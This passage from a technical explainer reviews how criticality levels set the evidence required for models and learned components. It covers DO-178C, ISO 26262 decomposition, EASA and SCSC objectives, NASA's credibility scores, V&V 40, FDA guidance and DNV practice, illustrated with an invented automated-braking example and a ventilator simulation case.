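| High | The twin doesn't run; the model interacts with more than 5 others | Danger is moderately or highly probable, for example because customers get the software without thorough tests on the vehicle |

Separate criteria make sense because a sensor model can do harm only by spoiling the twin's results. But the component criteria measure disruption to the twin more than harm at sea. An error that stops the twin from running has a high consequence, even though the developers would notice it at once. The consequence is only medium if the twin keeps running with slightly wrong depths, although the developers might then approve control software that fails at sea. Under strict inheritance, the depth model would take the level of the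 whole twin.

The criticality assessment is meant to determine how rigorous the checks should be. Every component model went through automated pass-or-fail tests, and two team members had to approve each code change. For the model of a sensor that measures speed and height above the seabed, the automated tests were sufficient because its formulas are simple. The fin model is more complicated, so its developers also sent the simulated vehicle on a mission over a flat, sandy seabed and checked whether it dived, surfaced and turned on command. The Bureau justifies this extra test by the fin model's complexity, which is different from its criticality.

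The engineers validated the complete twin by running the control software through a simulated mission that mimicked a real one and comparing the two sets of records. The errors in pitch, depth and rate of ascent had to stay below set percentages. When the engineers added a new depth-sensor model, they checked it and validated the whole configuration again.

Ratings for the parts are most useful if a team assigns them early. Debbink and Peters (2024), in *Understanding your Digital Twins*, describe a different twin, which Newport News Shipbuilding developed without the Bureau's guidance. Because its developers skipped the criticality step, it was difficult to fit the work that depends on criticality into the development process.

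### From crashes to missed images

A level determines how carefully the braking team has to check the detector, but not how well the detector has to perform. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, point out that safety requirements for automated driving usually concern the whole vehicle, while developers measure a detector's performance on images. They quote an earlier template for safety arguments, which includes the sample claims that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't explain how the detector's performance affects the crash rate.

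To fill this gap, Salay and colleagues define hazardous misperception patterns. Each pairs a driving situation with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. For example, an automated car waiting to turn left might fail to detect an oncoming car for several images in a row, decide that the road is clear and turn into its path. Analysts set limits on how often the situation arises, how often the dangerous sequence occurs and how often a crash follows. They then break down the limit on the sequence into testable limits on errors in single images, such as missing a vehicle less than 20 metres away.

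The braking function shows why an overall score isn't enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, so it needs about 18 metres to stop, which leaves 7 metres. The car moves 46 cm between images, so it will still stop in time if the detector misses the pedestrian in the first 15 images.

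Suppose two detectors each miss pedestrians in 20 of 400 images, so both score 95%. One misses only scattered single images, and the car stops. The other misses the first 20 images of this pedestrian, and the car hits her at about 20 km/h.

The patterns also let the team set priorities within a single part. The team needs much stronger evidence about runs of misses close to the car than about occasional misses far away. But the method depends on a complete list of dangerous situations, because the analysts set no limit for any they overlook. It also assumes that everything else in the vehicle works as designed, although Salay and colleagues let developers adjust this assumption, for instance by including a failure rate for the camera.

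### Inside a neural network

This process doesn't extend well to the layers or neurons inside the detector. Training adjusts the layers together, and they have no separate specifications that a tester could check. Decomposition doesn't apply because no layer can detect a pedestrian by itself. Under inheritance, every layer between the image and the bounding boxes takes the detector's level.

Developers can still rank neurons by switching them off one at a time and measuring how much the accuracy drops. This is a form of sensitivity analysis, and it has the same weaknesses. If two neurons both respond to people against low sun, switching off either one may change nothing, while switching off both makes the detector miss those people. A neuron that matters only for detecting wheelchair users will hardly affect the average accuracy if few test images show them. The ranking may also become useless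 after retraining, because the new network can use different neurons for the same functions.

Such a ranking might help engineers decide which of the network's stored numbers to protect against memory faults, since those faults affect individual numbers. But it is a poor reason to demand less evidence for the lowest-ranked neurons. Gaps in the training data can affect any neuron, and switching neurons off won't reveal the problem if the test images have the same gaps.

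A team might instead add a second network and split the level between the two. ISO's warning about duplicated software is relevant even if the networks have different designs. If both learn from photographs that show hardly any wheelchair users, both may fail to detect them. Werling and colleagues reduce this risk by training the camera, lidar and radar channels on independent data sets and examining the training tools for errors. They accept that different sensors can often minimise the influence of shared causes but can't eliminate it. Different training data alone therefore don't establish independence. The team would have to test both networks on the same difficult scenes and count how often they fail together, because even a small overlap can greatly increase the chance of a joint failure.

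### The braking function, part by part

Suppose the team gives level D to two requirements for the invented braking function: it shall brake for a pedestrian in the car's path, and it shall not brake hard without cause. A real manufacturer might start at a lower level for missed pedestrians because, as Werling and colleagues note, a responsible driver serves as a fallback. The braking team has not lowered the level to account for the driver.

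Every part of the camera chain inherits level D for both requirements. For instance, if the pre-processing code passes on an old image, the car may miss a pedestrian or stop for someone who has already crossed.

The radar in its present form doesn't reduce these levels. It reacts only to solid objects close ahead, which may be too late at 50 km/h, and it may filter out a pedestrian who is standing still. It therefore can't meet the first requirement by itself. Ordinary quality management is enough for the radar with respect to missed pedestrians, since the team doesn't rely on it to prevent them. It needs level D for false stops, because it can apply the brakes without the camera chain.

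Suppose the manufacturer then fits a better radar, which detects moving and stationary pedestrians early enough to stop, and the team shows that it is sufficiently independent of the camera chain. The team can now split the level for missed pedestrians into B + B:

| Part | Missed pedestrians, present radar | Missed pedestrians, better radar | False stops, either radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | D | B(D) | D |
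| Pre-processing | D | B(D) | D |
| Detector | D | B(D) | D |
| Stopping-distance formula | D | D | D |
| Tracker and braking logic | D | B(D) | D |
| Radar | QM | B(D) | D |

The formula for stopping distance stays at level D because, in this design, the new radar uses it too. If the formula assumes too much grip on a wet road, both the radar and the camera chain will trigger the brakes too late.

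The better radar lowers the detector's level for missed pedestrians, but the detector still needs level D evidence about false stops because either sensor can apply the brakes alone. If the car braked only when both sensors agreed, false stops would qualify for a lower level, but missed pedestrians would go back to level D because an error in either sensor could prevent braking. Adding a third sensor and a two-out-of-three vote would protect against single errors of both kinds. However, if no sensor could meet the requirements alone, every channel would stay at level D, just as BMW's channels kept their original level.

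## Assurance levels that prescribe the work to be done

The braking team now has a level for each part and must decide what evidence each level requires. The most established method is to follow a standard that lists what developers must do at each level. The team does the work and records the results, and the evidence counts as sufficient when it covers everything on the list. Developers have used this method for aircraft software for decades. It fits learned models badly because the lists were designed for programs written by people.

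### The five levels of DO-178C

DO-178C is the software standard that aviation regulators in both the United States and Europe accept. A safety assessment gives each piece of aircraft software a level from A to E, according to the worst effect its failure could have. The letters run in the opposite direction to those for road vehicles: Level A is the most demanding in aviation, whereas level D is in ISO 26262. Each level has a set of objectives that developers must show they have met:

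| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Required code coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Statements, decisions and individual conditions |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, perhaps injuries | 62 | 5 | Statements |
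| D | Minor: slightly more work or discomfort | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

The number of objectives increases most from Level D to Level C. Above Level C, the list hardly gets longer, but many more objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than the author checks the work. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) sets out some of these requirements. For example, an independent person must check the accuracy of the main requirements at Levels A and B, but not at C or D.

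Code coverage requirements also become stricter. Suppose the braking logic applies the brakes if a person is in the path and a collision is near, or if the radar raises an alarm. At Level C, tests have to run every statement in the code, and a single test in which the car brakes might do that. At Level B, they also have to make each decision come out both true and false. One test with all three conditions true and another with all three false could do this, but both would pass even if the programmer had confused every "and" with an "or".

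At Level A, tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Engineers call this modified condition/decision coverage, and here it takes four tests:

| Person in path | Collision near | Radar alarm | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Brake |
| No | Yes | No | Don't brake |
| Yes | No | No | Don't brake |
| Yes | No | Yes | Brake |

If the programmer has confused either word, at least one of these tests fails.

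### What a higher level can demand

A standard can require more at higher assurance levels by adding objectives, calling for more depth in each activity, making the checker more independent or setting a stricter pass mark. These options are separate, and standards combine them differently.

IEC 61508, for safety-related electronics, mostly varies the techniques across its four safety integrity levels, of which 4 is the most demanding. It grades each technique at each level. The 2010 edition recommends testing every statement at level 1 and highly recommends it from level 2 upwards. The condition coverage that DO-178C requires at Level A is highly recommended only at level 4. Developers may leave out a highly recommended technique if they justify the omission. The same edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

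The US defence standard *MIL-STD-882E* requires more tasks, which it calls a higher level of rigour, as the software criticality index approaches 1. At index 4, the team runs safety-specific tests. At index 3, it tests in more depth and analyses the requirements and architecture. At index 2 it also analyses the detailed design, and at index 1 the code itself. If the team leaves the tasks for index 1 unfinished, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high, even if nobody has found a fault.

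None of these lists contains a pass mark for a learned detector. DO-178C can keep the same pass mark at lower levels because conventional code can normally meet each of its requirements. A pedestrian detector will miss some people, so someone has to decide how many misses are acceptable, and that number should fall as criticality rises. Without a set limit, two teams could run the same tests to the same depth, with equally independent checkers, and still accept very different detectors.

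### What the lists miss in a neural network

A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. The program that runs the network mainly multiplies and adds these numbers and makes few decisions, so one image of an empty road can run every line of the detector's code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input also exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% neuron coverage. Tests of the detector could therefore reach full coverage of either kind without including a pedestrian.

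For conventional software, incomplete coverage is a useful warning. If no requirements-based test runs a piece of code, either the tests are inadequate, a requirement is missing, or the code does something that no requirement calls for. Coverage doesn't provide this warning for a neural network, because unwanted behaviour uses the same lines of code as wanted behaviour.

Traceability fails for a similar reason. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that at Level A, developers must be able to trace every system requirement down to the code and every piece of code back up to a requirement. Code without a requirement counts as a defect in the certification evidence, even if it works. But nobody can point to the weights that recognise a child's bicycle helmet, or say which requirement a particular weight fulfils.

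The written requirements are also incomplete, because the labelled photographs replace much of the specification. The braking team can test every written requirement and still miss that the photographs include too few wheelchair users, unless a requirement mentions wheelchairs.

### A neural network at Level D

Dmitriev and colleagues found that developers could nevertheless complete the existing list for a network at Level D, the least demanding level with any objectives. They assumed that the network learns by example during development and that its weights never change in flight. Their method works as follows:

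1. Engineers write the main requirements for the function in ordinary language.
2. They train the network before the software process begins.
3. They hand the trained network to the programmers as a detailed design, which the programmers turn into code.
4. Testers check the code against the main requirements, with both normal and abnormal inputs, and confirm that it works on the aircraft's computer.

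The third step matters most because none of DO-178C's many objectives for detailed requirements applies at Level D, and developers don't have to trace the weights to requirements or measure code coverage. Only nine of the standard's 43 verification objectives apply at this level, and Dmitriev and colleagues set aside two of those as irrelevant to their design.

They also considered treating the weights as a configuration file, which the standard allows for data such as lookup tables. But developers would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which is practical for a short table but not for a large network.

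The analysis convincingly demonstrates compliance. It is much weaker as evidence about the network, because the difficulties with traceability and coverage remain, even though Level D does not require them to be resolved. That may be acceptable when a failure would have only a minor effect. Level C, however, includes the objectives for detailed requirements, and Dmitriev and colleagues found no way to meet the ones for traceability.

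Collins Aerospace has tried the Level D route with a real function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. A small neural network replaces a slower conventional calculation, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the company gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of its training data and the results of performance tests. The company and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The evidence about the data and training went beyond what a literal reading of the Level D list would have required.

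### Keeping every objective at every level

Another approach is to write a list of objectives specifically for learned systems. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153B), published by SCSC (2022), a professional network for safety engineers, recommends keeping all objectives at every level of criticality and varying only the effort and evidence. A low-criticality model therefore still needs evidence about its data, whereas DO-178C drops whole topics at Level D.

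The guidance illustrates the idea with two levels. "Basic" is for models whose errors matter little, for instance because a highly reliable system monitors them, and "Very High" is a plausible maximum. For 19 objectives, it lists 24 activities at Basic and 81 at Very High. Some of them would apply to the braking function like this:

| Objective | Basic | Very High |
|---|---|---|
| The data capture the required behaviour | Document how the photographs relate to the streets, and check typical ones | Also check unusual photographs and rare but important events, and explore the data with experts |
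| Pre-processing introduces no errors | Document the code and protect it from accidental changes | Also define its requirements, show that it meets them and prevent unauthorised changes |
| The team measures performance objectively | Use common measures such as accuracy | Also use an independent data set, allow for unbalanced data and check for bias |
| Tests cover enough of the possible behaviour | Cover the inputs expected in use | Also cover failures, deliberate attacks and activity inside the network, and use mathematical proofs |
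| The software follows a suitable standard | Equivalent to DO-178C Level D | Equivalent to DO-178C Level A |

The braking team would use the Very High column for the detector and its photographs, because an error in either could kill someone. At Basic, by contrast, nobody has to define what the pre-processing code should do, so the team might never test whether it passes on an old image after a camera glitch.

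Basic surprisingly requires neither an independent data set nor protection against data leakage, in which information from the test images gets into training and makes the detector look better than it is. Either problem can make the measured accuracy meaningless, even for a model of low criticality. SCSC presents the two columns as an illustration and has less confidence in them than in the objectives.

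For many objectives, engineers don't yet know which techniques are good enough. SCSC therefore suggests that developers also record the plausible techniques they decided against and explain why. An independent reviewer can then judge the omissions, and should expect very strong reasons for them when criticality is high. This makes the assessment less mechanical but its outcome harder to predict.

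### Rules for learned components in December 2026

Knowing which evidence is relevant is easier than knowing how much is enough. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, by NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), made good progress on identifying relevant evidence. It focuses on neural networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in use, and covers evidence from the requirements and data to the finished aircraft system. For example, it recommends that developers check a model's performance during development, once its training is complete, and again after they have converted it into the program that will run on the aircraft. The last check matters because the aircraft's computer may be much less powerful than the one used for training, and the conversion can change the model's behaviour.

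Agogino and colleagues did not say how much of this evidence is sufficient at each level of criticality, or how to determine that level for a learned component. They intended to address sufficiency in a future revision. European regulators and an international standards committee have been working on the same question.

In March 2024, EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, published a detailed list of objectives in the second issue of its AI concept paper. For each objective and assurance level, a table specifies whether developers must meet the objective with independence, must meet it without independence, or may decide for themselves whether to meet it. Some objectives deal directly with learning and may require developers to quantify how much worse the model could perform on new data than on its training data, or to show that small changes in an image don't change the result.

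The list also depends on how the AI works with people. The AI assists them at EASA's AI Level 1 and works with them as a team at Level 2. This scale is largely separate from criticality, since a system that only assists a pilot can still be safety-critical.

EASA said it would initially accept only learned components that contain nothing at Level A or B, because experience was limited and some objectives on the list had no accepted method of compliance. Engineers also may not lower the level of an item inside the learned component, so they can't avoid the limit by splitting a requirement between two networks. A fault in the braking function could kill a few people, which would correspond to at least Level B in an aircraft. EASA's policy would therefore rule out a comparable learned component, however much evidence its developers had.

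These objectives are guidance, and the binding rules are still being developed. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would incorporate the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA was still working towards those specific requirements in September 2026.

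EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. It adds advanced automation, in which people may be absent during the operation, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) said that the assurance effort should match the safety risk and how much people rely on the AI. An AI tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently checks its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool's qualification should match the risk. This attention to reliance resembles NASA's idea of model influence.

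SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) is a presentation by the committee writing the planned international standard, which is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The draft covers models trained on labelled examples before use. It sets the objectives developers must meet and the documents they must produce according to how seriously a failure would affect the aircraft. This addresses the question that Agogino and colleagues left open, but only up to Level C. For air traffic software, which has its own scale, the draft goes one level further than EASA's 2024 limit.

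The standard has been delayed. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish in June 2026. In early December 2026 the standard was still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave 31 December as the target date. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA had already worried that the standard might arrive too late to support the agency's new rules.

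ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It extends ISO 26262 and the standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but doesn't perform well enough, and it addresses AI safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring in use. It also calls for an assurance argument that the AI meets its safety requirements, so a record of completed activities would not be enough for the braking team.

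### Does a completed list show safety?

Critics of prescribed lists object that completing one shows how much work a team did but doesn't show how safe its product is. Hawkins and Kelly made this argument about software in general, and the FAA has raised a similar concern about the draft aviation standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency finds too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the model that will be used in flight. The agency wants developers to set requirements for measurable characteristics of that model and show that the model meets them. These characteristics include precision, expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

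The process-based and product-based approaches overlap. EASA's list includes tests of the finished model's performance, stability and robustness. The FAA can't judge everything from the finished model. For example, it can't tell from a network's weights whether its data included snow-covered runways, so someone has to examine how the developers collected the data.

Zietsman notes that DO-178C also requires the evidence for each item on the list to support its objective and pass an independent review. At the higher levels, a test report that nobody has examined critically is not enough. Zietsman uses the comparison to promote his own method for checking AI governance documents, but his reading of the standard is sound.

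Defenders of lists can also point to practical advantages. A company knows in advance what it must do, and two companies with similar products face similar demands. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and equipment manufacturers, argue that without a common approval process, duplicate work would probably make machine learning too expensive for aircraft. An auditor can also check fairly easily whether an independent person reviewed the labels on a set of photographs. Deciding whether a long safety argument is convincing takes more skill, and two experts may disagree.

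Lists can also pass on experience. A coverage rule that catches confusion between "and" and "or" helps a programmer who has never made that mistake in a safety system. This defence is much weaker for the new lists for learned models. SCSC acknowledges that its objectives rest more on theory than on practice, and EASA limited the use of its list because experience was scarce. Even for conventional software, only field records can show whether a higher level leads to fewer failures.

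The strongest version of the objection is that the lists have no pass marks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the braking team follows the Very High list, checks its photographs for rare but important events, and finds 40 wheelchair users among 200,000 pedestrians. Without the list, it might never have counted them. But the team could add another 20 photographs and mark the item as complete, because the list doesn't specify how many are enough or how many wheelchair users the detector may miss.

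## Minimum credibility scores for models that inform decisions

In another method, assessors score a model on several aspects of its quality, and each score has to reach a credibility threshold, which should rise with criticality. NASA developed an influential version after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts.

### The Crater model

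During Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater. Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues explain in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* that Crater dated from the Apollo programme and originally modelled impacts by tiny meteoroids. Engineers later adapted it to the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. Crater overestimated damage within its validated range, and its precision outside that range was unknown. The foam's estimated size was 400 times larger than the range covered.

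Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick. The engineers discounted this result because Crater did not account for the denser lower layer of each tile and had overestimated the damage in tests with small projectiles. The second reason was weak, because an error measured on small projectiles is weak evidence of the error for a piece of foam 400 times larger. The analyst had formal training but had used Crater only twice before. The accident investigators found that tile experts had not been actively involved in interpreting the results, and that mission managers never received a full account of the assumptions and uncertainties.

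A better tile model might not have revealed the fatal damage, which was to the wing's reinforced carbon leading edge. Engineers assessed that part mainly from judgement and experience. The case is therefore much better evidence that decision-makers need to know when a model is being used outside its limits than that they should always believe its alarming predictions.

NASA did not fix the problem immediately. Blattnig and colleagues quote a 2005 review of its preparations for returning to flight, which found that NASA had spent tens of millions of dollars on models without a formal development plan or thorough outside review. Several of these models fed into one another, so their uncertainties compounded. NASA issued an interim standard in 2006 and a permanent one in 2008. The standard's overall goal was to convey the credibility of results properly to the people making critical decisions,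 which helps explain why it is stricter about reporting than about quality.

### NASA's eleven scores

The 2024 version of NASA's standard has eleven factors, each with levels from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. Five factors cover the model's development and six cover its use to produce a particular result. Data, reviews and management appear in both groups, so eight rows are enough to summarise them:

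| Factor | Level 2 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Data used to build the model; data fed into it | Most data traceable to formal documents, uncertainties estimated | All data traceable to the real system and acceptably accurate |
| Verification: does the model match its specification? | Documented checks of all features; most of the important errors meet requirements | Reliable checks of the complete model; all errors meet requirements |
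| Validation: does the model match reality? | Some important outputs match a representative system | All outputs match the real system across its whole operating range |
| Similarity to earlier uses | Within the model's limits, moderately different | Within the validated range, nearly identical |
| Uncertainty of the results | Most sources expressed in numbers | Statistical analysis of every output, covering all known sources |
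| Robustness: do small changes in the inputs matter? | Known for a few parameters (under 20%) | Known for most (over 50%), and for many combinations |
| Review of development; review of use | Formal review by internal peers | Independent reviewers also reproduce the outcomes |
| Management of development; management of use | Documented and approved process | Measurements and user feedback lead to improvements |

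A model reaches a level only if it meets every condition for that level. NASA also advises against combining the scores, since excellent management can't make up for missing validation.

On these scales, the Columbia analysis would probably have scored no more than 1 for either similarity to earlier uses or validation with foam of that size. Another NASA requirement addresses the Crater problem more directly. Analysts who use a model outside its validated range must attach a warning that gives the limit, how far they exceeded it and the likely effect on the results.

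The validation score is partly subjective because each project defines what counts as a favourable comparison with reality. NASA's minimum is that the uncertainty ranges of the model and the measurements overlap. Suppose the braking team's driving simulator predicts a stopping distance of 18 metres and track tests give 20.5 metres (invented figures). If each is uncertain by 1 metre, the ranges don't overlap and the comparison fails. If the simulator is instead uncertain by 3 metres, its range extends to 21 metres and the comparison could pass. A project that adopted only the minimum would therefore favour a less informative model.

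### How criticality affects the thresholds

NASA's standard says that criticality "informs" the minimum scores and requires each project to record the ones it chooses, but it doesn't require any particular level or give a table for converting a red or yellow criticality result into scores. Managers, technical authorities, stakeholders or customers may set the thresholds. NASA's technical authority must ensure that the project's acceptance criteria are appropriate. Blattnig and colleagues explain that technical authorities have funding independent of the programmes they oversee, which should make it easier for them to insist on a demanding threshold.

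Projects choose their acceptance criteria early, while developing the model's concept, so developers can focus their effort where the thresholds are highest. At the end, analysts report each score, its threshold and any gap. If a score is below its threshold, they must add an explicit warning and at least a qualitative estimate of how much the shortfall matters.

The standard doesn't forbid using a model that misses a threshold. Decision-makers may give its results less weight, which is sensible if they have other information. If the model is their only source, giving it less weight leaves them with little basis for a decision.

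### ASME V&V 40

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published the V&V 40 standard in 2018 for simulations of medical devices. According to *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation* (Hennigs, Danielson and colleagues, 2026), developers first state the question they want to answer and the model's context of use. They then rate model risk from influence and consequence, much as NASA rates criticality.

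The developers next choose how rigorous each credibility activity should be. They divide verification, validation and uncertainty analysis into factors, describe several grades of rigour for each factor, and select one grade as the goal. If the factor is the number of patients in a comparison, grade a might be a handful, grade b several dozen and grade c a statistically representative sample. Higher model risk calls for higher grades, but the goals can differ between factors.

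NASA defines its levels in the same general terms for every kind of model, whereas V&V 40 grades can be written for a particular discipline. Discipline-specific grades are more meaningful to specialists but harder to compare between projects. A grade b for one heart-valve model may involve far more work than a grade b for another.

### The FDA's seven steps for AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a similar approach for AI in drug development. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft guidance document from January 2025. In announcing it, the FDA said it had drawn on experience with more than 500 submissions with AI components since 2016. The framework has seven steps:

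1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the model's context of use.
3. Assess model risk from the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use.

The plan has to cover matters specific to learned models, such as how developers collected the training data, selected the inputs and managed the test data. The FDA encourages companies to discuss model risk and the plan with the agency early. If the model proves inadequate, a company can, for example, gather more evidence or reduce the model's influence on the decision.

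In *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes*, Smith, Fakhouri and colleagues (2026) apply the steps to clinical trials. Three of the four work at the company Unlearn.AI, and the fourth, Tala Fakhouri, was a contact for the FDA's draft. Their model predicts how each patient would do without the new treatment. Statisticians use the predictions to remove some of the variation between patients, so the trial needs fewer people.

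In a simple trial, the required number of patients is multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the predictions and the actual outcomes. Suppose a trial would need 1,000 patients for a 90% chance of detecting the treatment's effect. If the company expects r to be 0.5, it can plan for 750. If r turns out to be only 0.3, the trial needs 910, and with 750 the chance of detecting the effect falls to about 84%.

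Smith and colleagues rate the consequence of this error as low because the trial remains scientifically valid, its safety protections are unaffected and the company bears the risk. They rate the model's influence from low to high, depending on how far it reduces the number of patients the trial needs. The low rating for consequence is debatable because, as they acknowledge, an effective treatment might fail to win approval, and patients who needed it would then go without. A company could limit this danger by checking the model's performance partway through the trial, without revealing which patients received the treatment, and recruiting more people if necessary.

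The guidance was still a draft when Smith and colleagues applied it in 2026, and no final version appears to have been published since. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reported in July that leadership turnover at the FDA had made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain. The seven steps do not appear to have changed, but the FDA (2026) explained on a web page in November that federal agencies now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.

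### A simulated patient on a ventilator

Hennigs and colleagues carried out a complete assessment of a medical simulation they had built of a patient on a ventilator. Patients often have to come off a ventilator gradually, and developers could use the simulation to test software that reduces the support step by step before trying it on people. The team has not yet run those tests.

The model's influence was rated medium because developers would also use laboratory tests, studies in living subjects and clinical data. The consequence of a wrong decision was rated low because ventilator alarms, doctors and later tests would prevent harm. Together, these ratings made the model risk medium-low.

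This rating arguably counts the later tests twice, once to reduce influence and again to reduce consequence. The paper also describes the simulation as a moderate factor in deciding whether the software is safe for patients, and a wrong decision could injure someone. If the team had rated the consequence without credit for the later tests, it might have needed considerably more evidence.

A result was acceptable if it lay within a 90% confidence interval or if its mean absolute percentage error was at most 10%. Where neither criterion applied, a well-reasoned justification was enough. The team carried out nine tests and rated each on several criteria, with 1 for weak, 2 for moderate, 3 for good and, on some criteria, 4 for very good:

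| Test | Compared with | Result | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of breathing volume on gases in the lungs | Literature | Within the 90% interval | 2.00 |
| Effect of blood bypassing the working parts of the lungs | Literature | Within the 90% interval | 1.90 |
| Response to changes in oxygen and carbon dioxide | Literature | Within the 90% interval, error below 10% | 1.80 |
| Response to different levels of ventilator support | Literature | Error below 10% | 1.90 |
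| Patient and ventilator out of step | Literature | Difference below 5% | 2.00 |
| Lung mechanics in chronic obstructive lung disease | Clinical data | Results in a separate paper | 2.25 |
| Lung volume and exhaled carbon dioxide | Four ventilated patients | See the next table | 1.58 |
| Plausibility of the equations and behaviour | Literature and experts | Experts agreed with the predicted effects | 3.29 |
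| Known effects that nobody programmed in | Literature and experts | Reproduced, including air trapped by rapid breathing | 2.67 |

The test with four patients is the most informative because it measured the model's predictions directly. For each patient, the team adjusted the model to an initial stretch of data, fixed its settings and predicted a later stretch. In the next table, R² measures how closely the prediction follows the data, with 1 for a perfect match, and the typical error is the root mean square error:

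| Patient | Lung volume: R² | Lung volume: typical error | Carbon dioxide: R² | Carbon dioxide: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: ventilator pressure changed | 0.811 | 117.6 ml | 0.950 | 3.93 mmHg |
| 2: prediction over about eight minutes | 0.913 | 81.2 ml | 0.932 | 4.51 mmHg |
| 3: reference case | 0.967 | 41.5 ml | 0.977 | 2.81 mmHg |
| 4: disturbed carbon dioxide signal | 0.975 | 21.4 ml | 0.921 | 8.13 mmHg |

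Adjusting the model to each patient helped a great deal. Without it, the typical volume error for patient 3 in the later stretch would have been 130.9 ml. Patient 1 was the hardest test for lung volume, because the ventilator's setting changed after the adjustment. The error was about 15% of that patient's normal breath. Hennigs and colleagues attribute part of this error to the way they reconstructed volume from airflow, and the large carbon dioxide error for patient 4 to a probable measurement fault. Both explanations are plausible, but there isn't enough data to confirm either.

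The verdicts on the separate factors were mixed:

- **Comparison with the literature:** The outputs agreed well. The rigour of the comparisons and the amount of data were generally moderate, and the range of patients and the detail about them were too limited.
- **Adjustment to patients:** The fit was strong, and the choice of inputs and the rigour were good. The range of outputs was moderate and the sample size was weak.
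- **Plausibility:** The experts' endorsement and the overall plausibility were good, with small gaps in the justification of some equations and inputs.
- **Unprogrammed effects:** Identification and consistency were good, while relevance, confirmation and impact were moderate. The paper rates reproducibility as good in one passage and moderate in another.
- **Verification:** The team had made basic checks but had not finished reviewing the code, testing every sub-model or measuring numerical errors.

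The team judged the model fit for its medium-low-risk purpose, provided that verification is completed. It relied on engineering judgement about the evidence as a whole and used the scores only as a supplement, which was prudent because the scores are unreliable. The overall mean of 2.15 averages the nine test means, so the seven ratings for plausibility count as much as the twelve for the four patients. The plausibility test also graded the equations' sources partly by how often they were cited and how well known their authors were, which is poor evidence that an equation suits this model.

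A separate score for how well the evidence fits the context of use was 2.5, or "good". Adjustment to patients contributed a 3.0 because this score counted only the relevance of the evidence, not the number of patients. NASA's approach would have kept the weak sample size visible.

The verdict is reasonable for exploring how weaning software behaves, but the evidence doesn't yet support using the simulation to decide that the software is safe. V&V 40 treats verification as a prerequisite because, without it, a good match with patients could come from two errors that cancel out. Hennigs and colleagues accept that they will have to re-evaluate all their validation results once verification is complete. They also say that riskier uses would need larger patient groups and independent validation.

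### Targets based on severity and uncertainty

DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, sets the target differently in its recommended practice for simulation models, DNV-RP-0513. Engineers rate the severity of a failure and their uncertainty about whether the model represents the relevant aspects of reality. DNV's *Accuracy and assurance in co-simulations* shows how these two ratings determine the confidence level the model needs:

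| Uncertainty about the model | Minor | Significant | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 3 | 4 | Not trusted |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The uncertainty rating depends on the model's size and complexity, the novelty of the design and application, the accuracy of the input data and how much engineers know about the subject. A familiar model of a simple crane would therefore need less assurance than a new model of an unusual one, even if both cranes could kill someone.

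DNV adjusts the assurance activities to the confidence level. Engineers also write requirements for accuracy and valid input ranges into a design contract, and plan how to verify and validate the model against them. The contract specifies how the model will report that it is operating outside its qualified range. NASA's method uses criticality to set a minimum score for the finished evidence, whereas DNV's confidence level mainly determines how much checking the engineers do.

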